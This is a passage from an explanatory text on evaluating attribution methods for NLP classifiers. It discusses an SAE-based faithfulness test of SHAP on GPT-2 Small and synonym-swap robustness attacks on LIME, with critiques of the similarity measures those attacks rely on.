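Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores on SST-2 by changing a language model's internal state instead of its text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 32,768 features for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained two sentiment classifiers, known as probes, on these features. The logistic regression was 76.1% accurate, and the network with one hidden layer was 73.5% accurate.

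The relevance scores explain the probes. The researchers checked them in GPT-2 itself by increasing one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's logit for "wonderful" rose relative to its logit for "awful". Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear probe, where SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input give identical scores. For the network probe, it was 0.28 with both SHAP and integrated gradients. The sign of a score did not predict the direction of the effect. When the researchers repeated the test on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

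The three methods agreed with one another much more closely on the network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they are faithful. But their design may exaggerate the failure, because the scores were computed for a probe while the effects come from GPT-2, which may use the same features differently.

The network probe's weights hardly correlated with the attribution scores (0.004 to 0.037), and the difference in their formulas may explain this. A feature's weight here is the length of its vector of connections to the hidden layer, whereas its attribution score also depends on how active the feature is and what the network does with the hidden layer. The comparison therefore resembles the earlier one between a gradient and gradient times input.

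Averaging over sentences probably makes matters worse. In the linear probe, a feature's average score is

weight × (mean activation in 2,000 test sentences − mean activation in 100 baseline sentences).

The test and baseline sentences are both random samples from the same data, so a feature's mean differs between them only by chance. If a feature with a weight of 2 has a mean of 0.30 in the test sentences and 0.32 in the baseline, its score is −0.04. Another baseline sample with a mean of 0.28 would give +0.04. This could explain why the signs of the average scores were uninformative, while the linear probe's raw weights predicted the direction of the effects fairly well (0.41). The methods for the network probe all use the same two samples, so chance differences could also make them agree.

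Scores for single sentences don't have this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, the signs of these scores matched the direction of the effects better than the signs of the average scores did. For the linear probe, the correlation was 0.14 for single-sentence scores and −0.31 for average scores.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, the scores distinguished the features that had changed from random others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and warn that one feature's lack of effect doesn't show that no feature matters. The deletion test left out sentences with two or more sentiment words, where redundancy would have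 mattered, because the remaining word would still carry the sentiment.

### Swapping in synonyms

If a classifier treats "great" and "superb" alike, replacing one with the other should hardly change the explanation. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, look for replacements that change LIME's explanation as much as possible:

1. Set aside common function words and the words that LIME ranks highest, and order the rest by how much deleting each one changes the prediction.
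2. For each word, try replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech.
3. Keep a replacement if the predicted class and the meaning of the text stay the same and LIME's ranking moves further from the original.
4. Stop at a maximum number of replacements.

In a description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the relevance ranking, while the predicted illness stayed the same.

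Part of the measured instability comes from LIME's sampling rather than from synonyms. The researchers ranked the words in each unchanged text using LIME's default 5,000 samples, then compared that ranking with those from other sample sizes between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity was 82% for short tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for IMDB reviews. A similarity of 70% after a synonym swap in an IMDB review could therefore be due to sampling alone.

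A change in the explanation can also be correct. The swap has to preserve the predicted class, but the probability can change, so a classifier may respond less strongly to "fine" than to "great". A faithful method should then give "fine" a lower score.

The measure of similarity can create further instability. A common choice is the Jaccard index, the number of words that two explanations share divided by the number of distinct words in both:

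J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Burger (2025), in *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, gives an example of two seven-word explanations, the second of which replaces three words from the first, including "worried" with "alarmed". The explanations share four of ten distinct words, so their Jaccard index is J = 0.40. The index treats "worried" and "alarmed" as unrelated, although "alarmed" took the place of "worried" at rank three. Burger pairs each word with its replacement and adds the similarity of their embeddings to the count of shared words, which raises the result to 0.64. If the denominator stays at ten, the three pairs together count as 2.4 shared words.

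With this weighting, the share of attacks that pushed the similarity below 50% fell from 88% to 0% on tweets and from 98% to 8% on symptom descriptions. For one version of rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, the shares stayed at 40% and 24%. Much of the instability in the Jaccard results therefore came from the index itself.

The weighting can only raise the similarity, so it was bound to produce a lower estimate. It corrects a real error, but the new figures may be too favourable to LIME. The attacks were designed to lower the unweighted measures, and attacks aimed at the weighted ones might succeed more often. Burger, however, argues that the results understate the benefit of weighting. Burger also suggests a thesaurus as an alternative to embeddings. This would be safer for sentiment because a thesaurus would not count "good" and "bad" as similar.

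Synonym swaps can reveal redundancy when credit moves from one word to another. In the earlier max-pooling example, LRP gives "great" all the relevance. Replacing "great" with the weaker "fine" would move all the relevance to "wonderful". Burger's weighting would still count this as a change because it pairs "great" with "fine", not with "wonderful".

As with ExCIR's rankings, stability alone does not show that the right words get credit. If either word of praise is still enough on its own after the swap, leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 before and after, so the scores are stable even though neither word gets credit.
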